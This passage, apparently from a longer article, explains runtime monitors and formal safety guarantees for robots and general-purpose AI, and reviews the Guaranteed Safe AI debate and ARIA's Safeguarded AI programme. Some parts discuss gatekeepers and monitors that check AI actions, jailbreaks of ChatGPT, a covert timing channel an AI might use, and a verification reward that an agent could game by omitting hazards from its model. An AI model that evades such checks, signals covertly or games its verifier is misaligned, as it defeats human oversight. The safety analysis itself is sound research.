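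Suppose the delivery robot moves at 1 m/s among pedestrians who walk at up to 1.5 m/s. It can accelerate at 1 m/s² and brake at 2 m/s², and the monitor runs every 0.05 seconds.

| Situation | Required distance |
|---|---|
| As described | 1.19 m |
| Checks only every 0.5 seconds | 3.06 m |
| Position may be wrong by 0.1 m | 1.29 m |
| Measured speed may be wrong by 0.1 m/s | 1.32 m |
| Brakes work at half strength | 2.25 m |

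Engineers should calculate such distances from the formula, because the paper's table of examples for moving obstacles repeats the distances for stationary ones. Its first row gives 0.61 metres where the formula gives 1.70.

The third requirement, and the weakest part of the scheme, is a fallback action that is safe despite the deviation just detected. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, define a fallback as a program that chooses only actions permitted by the verified controller. They prove that replacing a bad decision with a fallback keeps the system safe as long as the physics follows the model afterwards. Their theorem for a failed model monitor is less useful, because it shows only that the system would have stayed safe if the fallback had started at the last state that passed and the physics had then followed the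 model. The alarm comes one check later, after the physics has departed from the model.

For example, wet leaves may halve the robot's braking power. After 0.05 seconds of braking from 1 m/s, the monitor can detect that the speed has fallen by 0.05 m/s instead of 0.1 m/s. But the fallback is to brake, which the robot is already doing, so it can avoid the pedestrian only if it was already keeping 2.25 metres away. Engineers therefore need to assume a limit on how far the physics can depart from the model, and build that limit into the distances the robot keeps or into the prediction monitor. Without such a limit, Mitsch and Platzer promise only early detection and a best effort to reduce the danger.

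Even a successful stop may not satisfy the specification. The distance rule guarantees *passive safety*, meaning the robot is standing still in any collision. If a cyclist rides into the stationary robot, the rule has worked, but the delivery still ends in a collision. Mitsch and colleagues also verified a stricter rule, *passive friendly safety*, under which the robot leaves others enough room to stop, but this requires assumptions about their braking and reaction times.

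### Noisy and missing measurements

Measurements from real sensors will almost never satisfy an exact equation such as x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, so the monitor has to tolerate some error. In their 2018 paper, Mitsch and Platzer assume that each measurement is within Δ of the true value. The monitor then checks whether *some* pair of true values within Δ of the two measurements fits the model. This check alone would be too lenient, so the offline proof must show that the controller is safe for *every* true value within Δ of its measurement. For imprecise motors, the monitor similarly checks whether some permitted error in carrying out the command explains the outcome.

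A monitor that compares only two measurements at a time can miss slow drift. If each measurement can be off by up to Δ, then over n steps the true value can move up to 2Δ(n + 1) away from the model's prediction without an alarm. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, an aircraft measures another's constant speed of 0.5 with an error of up to 0.1. After ten steps, the undetected drift could be as large as 2.2, more than four times the speed.

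The remedy is for the monitor to keep a running range for the true value. Suppose a sensor accurate to within 0.1 measures a constant speed and gives successive readings of 0.55, 0.42, 0.36 and 0.30. No two neighbouring readings differ by more than 0.2, so a check that compares only neighbours passes them all. But the first reading puts the true speed between 0.45 and 0.65, the second narrows this to 0.45–0.52, and the third to 0.45–0.46. The fourth puts the speed at 0.40 or less, which is outside the remaining range, so the monitor raises an alarm.

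Allowing for sensor error widens the safety margin, causes more false alarms and makes the formula longer. In simulations of the water tank with sensor error, 6% of the steps that the monitor accepted broke the model, and the monitor raised alarms on about 7% of the steps that fitted the model. At that rate, a robot that checks 20 times a second would average more than one false alarm per second. For the wheeled robot, the formula that allowed for sensor error had about 11,000 operations and took about half an hour to generate. The guarantee also fails if a sensor's error exceeds Δ.

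For the delivery robot's earlier list of mismatches, the monitors would give these results:

| Mismatch | Can a monitor catch it? |
|---|---|
| The 8-bit network chooses an unsafe speed | Yes, before the robot carries out the command |
| The planning program freezes | Yes, because the next decision is late, if the monitor runs separately |
| The brakes fade | Only once the robot has braked too weakly |
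| Lidar reports open space at a glass shopfront | Only if another sensor detects the glass |
| A cyclist swerves and falls | No, because the model has no variable for it |
| A new school brings more children | Not from any single step |

### Noticing that a probability is wrong

The last case needs a different kind of monitor, one that accumulates evidence over multiple steps. In the robot's Markov model, a collision has probability 0.001 at every step, so a collision is consistent with the model. A single step can refute the model only if the model assigns it probability zero.

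Suppose the collision probability has risen to 0.003 per step. With the usual arrival probability of 0.099, 2.9% of deliveries now end in a collision instead of 1%, which uses up nearly all of the margin below 3%. A standard way to detect such a change is a *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) test. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. Each collision triples the score, because a collision is three times as likely at 0.003 as at 0.001. Each step without a collision multiplies it by 0.997/0.999. If the score falls below 1, the monitor resets it to 1, and when the score reaches a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The averages are:

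| Threshold | Steps between false alarms at 0.001 | Steps to notice 0.003 | Collisions meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,600 | 1,400 | 4 |
| 100 | 153,000 | 3,100 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 million | 4,900 | 15 |

With a threshold of 100, the robot makes more than 300 deliveries and has nine collisions before the alarm goes off, while the original model predicts three collisions in that time.

Without the reset, the test works like the earlier bet for stopping a test early, and its score typically shrinks to about 0.0001 during 10,000 normal steps. If the collision probability then rises to 0.003, the monitor needs about 10,800 more steps and 32 collisions to detect the change.

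A company with 100 robots can pool their data and detect the change after about 31 steps per robot. Pooling shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of collisions before the alarm, which is still about nine across the fleet.

Breaches of an interval take longer to detect. The robot's worst-case collision rate of 2.44% assumed a collision probability of at most 0.002 per step. If that probability is 0.003, the worst case becomes 3.6%, and the robot no longer provably meets the requirement. With a threshold of 100, the monitor needs about 17,000 steps and 52 collisions to distinguish 0.003 from 0.002. A wide interval makes the proof more robust but small breaches harder to detect.

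Engineers can reduce the harm by counting a more frequent and less harmful event. Suppose near misses, such as emergency stops within half a metre of a person, are ten times as common as collisions and increase in the same proportion. The monitor detects the change after about 300 steps, during which the robot has about one collision on average. This method requires the ratio of near misses to collisions to stay the same, but a lidar fault that keeps the robot from detecting people may cause more collisions and fewer emergency stops.

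If the probability of a rare event triples, a monitor with a threshold of 100 needs about nine occurrences on average to detect the change, however rare the event is. A delivery company might tolerate nine scraped bumpers, but even one occurrence is too many for a failure that could kill many people. For such failures, the monitor has to check for earlier warning signs or for broken assumptions that a single step can reveal.

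## Claims of guaranteed safety for general-purpose AI

Failures that could kill many people are the main worry of researchers who want safety proofs for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can attempt almost any task. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone can't rule such failures out. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, for example, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want developers of dangerous systems to supply a quantitative guarantee. Their design has three parts:

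- The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable, for example by limiting the probability of harm.
- The **verifier** produces a proof or a bound showing that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification in the world model.

The verifier supplies the proof premise of the transfer argument. Preservation follows if the world model is conservative, meaning that it permits everything the real world might do, and the proposal asks for this wherever feasible. The fit premise is that the world model really is conservative, which needs evidence from outside the proof. It is a separate question whether the specification captures what people mean by harm.

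Dalrymple and colleagues grade kinds of world model by how much safety each would provide if successfully built. The last column adds what would support the fit premise.

| Level | World model | Evidence for fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions are implicit in the training data | No stated claim to check |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Tests of its predictions |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models | Tests, and agreement with models that scientists have written |
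| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Tests and expert judgement |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Physics, and measurements of the starting conditions |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | Only that the machine runs the verified program correctly |

A high level doesn't guarantee a good fit. An expert can read every number in the delivery robot's three-state chain, as Level 3 requires, and still miss that it has no state for a frozen planning program. Level 5 avoids the problem by restricting the specification to inputs and outputs. That allows "never prints a stored password" but rules out "never hits a pedestrian", which is about the world. One system can combine several levels, such as Level 5 for its sensors and a weaker level for the behaviour of people.

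### Incomplete rules and unknown starting conditions

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the premise that the model fits the real system will fail for most serious threats. Nobody has a complete set of rules from which a computer could derive what a new virus does to a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, while a body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with complete rules, a simulation would need starting conditions, which are hard to measure. Google researchers spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

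Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied to this and other criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann points out that a conservative model doesn't have to be exact. A model that allows any temperature below 50 can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. A proof can also cover a set of starting conditions, so nobody has to measure them completely.

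A conservative model does not have to match the system exactly, and many of the methods described earlier use one. But it can still leave something out, as the racing car's model left out reflective walls. Someone has to show that the model permits everything that can happen, and it also has to exclude enough for the proof to succeed.

Ammann's example of a virus shows both difficulties. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, one could check every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This takes far less computation than simulating a body, although it would ban some useful gene therapies. But it supports a narrower claim than "harmless", because, as Dickson notes, someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA. A reliable bound for every pair would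 also require a good model of how proteins bind, and Ammann accepts that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests the simpler rule that a DNA synthesis machine should make only sequences on a list that a safety board has approved. This answers Dickson's objection by removing biology from the proof, since the machine only has to compare a sequence with a list. The board still has to judge which sequences are safe, and nobody can make a new sequence until the board approves it.

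Dalrymple and colleagues also explain how to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that is provably safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is the earlier step-by-step bound, and it weakens over long runs. With ε = 0.001, it guarantees only a 37% probability of safety over 1,000 actions. A small ε is also hard to justify for an AI that searches for the best plan, because the search may favor plans whose results the model overestimates.

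They also argue that any AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is weak support for the fit premise, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong.

### Specification, implementation and reality

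Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, raises a more general objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that there are substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. On this view, a world model only moves the problem, because developers then have to show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. Both points are right, because stating an assumption explicitly makes it easier to check but doesn't make it more likely to be true.

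On the implementation, Hatfield-Dodds argues that networks with billions of parameters are far too large to verify, and that treating their floating-point numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions irrelevant. The claim about real numbers is too strong for small, ordinarily trained networks, since Murray found no false certificates at the usual settings. Ammann largely agrees about size, but replies that nobody has to verify the large network. A small verified program, the *gatekeeper*, checks each proposed action before it takes effect, much like the controller monitors described earlier. This answers the objection about size wherever a program can recognise a dangerous action.

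Dickson illustrates the gap between software and reality with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that the landing software wouldn't fail because of bugs, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have lowered the failure rate only to about 40%.

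Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that a machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and hardware that reveals tampering. These can show that the machine runs the verified program, but not that physical parts such as its brakes work.

Dickson's criticism that advocates mostly promise a failure rate of 0% does not apply to the 2024 proposal. As Martinez Suñe replied, the proposal allows specifications that limit the probability of harm, like the robot's 3%. Such a specification still needs evidence about probabilities, which is difficult to collect.

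Most participants favour runtime monitors. In the comments on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". But a proof about a model holds only under certain conditions, so a monitor is still useful for checking whether those conditions are met.

Ammann describes one such arrangement, the *black-box simplex architecture*, in which a capable but untrusted controller runs alongside a simple backup. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two, and the backup takes over when this is no longer certain. Proofs that cover only a few steps can therefore protect a system for as long as it runs. This answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees would last only for short periods, if there is a safe state to return to. The operators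 of a power grid may have one, but a system that sends messages to people may not, because nobody can undo a message once it has been read.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers already write adequate models for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings they know or can control. Ammann expects the approach to suit power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of powerful AI to show that it is important. Ammann answers that verified power, water and computer systems would limit the damage a dangerous AI could do. That is plausible, but the guarantee would cover those systems rather than the AI itself.

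### Language-model agents

A *language-model agent* reads text, chooses a software tool to use, reads the result and repeats this until the task is done. Suppose a delivery company uses one to read customers' messages and dispatch its robots. In tests, 1% of requests end with a robot going somewhere it shouldn't, and the company allows up to 3%.

A model of this agent has no obvious set of states. If the state is the whole conversation, a text of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible values. Long conversations almost never repeat, so testers can't estimate probabilities by counting. If the only state is "working", the agent isn't Markov, because it may be far more dangerous just after reading a malicious message. Engineers have to choose a grouping between these extremes, with no standard way to do it.

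Tests also differ from use in many small ways. Liu and colleagues list typing errors, tools with overlapping functions, requests that time out, incomplete replies and hidden fees. Their main example is the user's language. They cite a study that measured how often agents made invalid tool calls:

| Language model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
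| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

The agents often understood the request and picked the right tool, but filled in values in the user's language where the tool expected English. All five did better in Igbo than in Chinese, although there is far less Igbo text to learn from, so the errors don't simply reflect how well a model knows a language. Newer models may make fewer of these errors.

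For Qwen3-Next-80B, switching from English to Chinese changes the probability of an invalid call by 0.41. After five calls, the step-by-step bound allows a difference of 93 percentage points, so a guarantee for English gives almost no information about Chinese. Once engineers know about this mismatch, they can have a program check the values before each call, or use an interval that covers both languages. Liu and colleagues recommend randomly varying the language, tools and failures in tests. This helps only with variations that someone thinks to include, and another company can change a tool after the test.

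People also change their behaviour in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, so a million safe miles may be weak evidence about the next million. They suggest assuming that each person could behave in any of a set of ways and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. This works for pedestrians if engineers can defend a limit on walking speed, but nobody knows a comparable limit on what a persuasive message might make its reader do.

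Ammann proposes limiting how much the AI can communicate. If the verifier proves that an answer is the only correct one, the AI can only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. But many useful tasks, such as writing a program, have more than one correct answer. A commenter adds that the AI might convey more information through how long it takes to answer.

Attackers are a harder problem because they choose the inputs. Suppose someone finds a message that makes the dispatching agent send a robot to a forbidden place half the time. The company will miss its 3% requirement if about 4% or more of requests contain that message. Tests on ordinary requests can't show how often attackers will use it, so the guarantee has to hold for every message. A gatekeeper can provide such a guarantee for some specifications. If it accepts only routes on an approved map, no message can make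 the agent dispatch a robot anywhere else. But the gatekeeper can't determine whether the agent's reply to a customer is misleading.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026), a research agenda rather than an experiment, proposes that agents build and verify models as they work. A language model turns observations into a program for a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM or Storm. The checker tests the program against the specification, and the language model uses any counterexamples to revise it. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse delivery agent finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the agent has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. Delgrange therefore wants the agent to keep estimating how reliable each part of its model is, so that the verifier can treat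 the shortcut as uncertified.

That would provide evidence for the fit premise, but Delgrange also suggests rewarding the language model when its programs pass verification, which could weaken the premise. A program that omits forklifts passes more easily than one that includes them, so the reward would also have to depend on how well the program predicts new observations.

### An argument that certification is impossible

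Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify that a general AI will stay safe as it modifies itself. The argument uses Rice's theorem of 1953. Take any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. Gumbau Mezquita applies this to the property "the next modification doesn't change whether the program is safe", under these main assumptions:

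- The AI can be any computer program, with no limit on memory.
- Safety depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs.
- A fixed, computable rule turns each version into the next.
- If two programs compute the same outputs, their next versions do too, however different their code.
- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

The fourth assumption is unrealistic, because a system that edits its own code may turn two equivalent programs into very different ones.

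The theorem doesn't establish Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that no algorithm can decide whether the next version of a program will be safe, even when the present version is known to be safe. In the paper's own example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule for producing the next version turns every program into one that answers at most one input. The next version is therefore predictably unsafe, although no algorithm can decide whether the present version is safe. The conclusion does hold for some other rules. If a safe program will rewrite itself to do harm once a certain calculation finishes, no algorithm can predict for every such calculation whether the program will become harmful.

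Even a correct version of the argument would leave a lot of room for verification. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs, as they did for the seL4 kernel. Omohundro similarly replies to sceptics that engineers can design systems so that their safety is provable. A verifier can also reject anything it can't prove safe, and an AI could be allowed to install only updates that come with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if the system can modify itself in only a few permitted ways, though this limits how far it can improve itself. He also accepts that exhaustive search can in principle verify a fixed, finite system, although the search may take impossibly long.

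The claimed conflict between safety and generality also depends on how "narrow" is defined. Gumbau Mezquita calls a system "narrow" once the function it computes stops changing. A language model with fixed weights would then be narrow, even if it could do thousands of different jobs.

Another theorem in the paper shows that, for any verifier that checks a program's behaviour only on a finite set of inputs, some program will behave well on those inputs and badly on others. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't apply to a proof that uses the program's code to reason about all inputs.

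Gumbau Mezquita addresses only the proof premise. Even if an algorithm could decide every case, people would still need evidence that the world model fits reality. Gumbau Mezquita also doesn't claim that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

### What the UK programme now funds

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first and Ammann directs now. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

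The plan changed in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled a planned competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. According to Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme moved £18 million from that work to open-source tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. In May 2026, the tools were fully funded, but some of the money for applications was still unallocated. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

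Its first application is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. One precedent is HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a helicopter. Ammann wants to move on to computer chips, energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. For scientific models, such as those of the climate or the economy, the thesis suggests that the aim may have to shift from correctness to consistency.

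This order roughly matches how easy it is to support the fit premise. People designed the message formats a firewall handles, so a proof can cover every possible message, including those attackers choose. No comparable description exists for a national economy. But ARIA's stated reasons for starting with cybersecurity are that AI is making attacks on software easier and that results in information technology come quickly. The choice is therefore only indirect evidence about where the programme's leaders expect proofs to transfer.

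Ammann's list of unsolved problems includes Dickson's question of how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system at issue. According to the thesis, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. Part of the tool funding therefore goes to helping people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.
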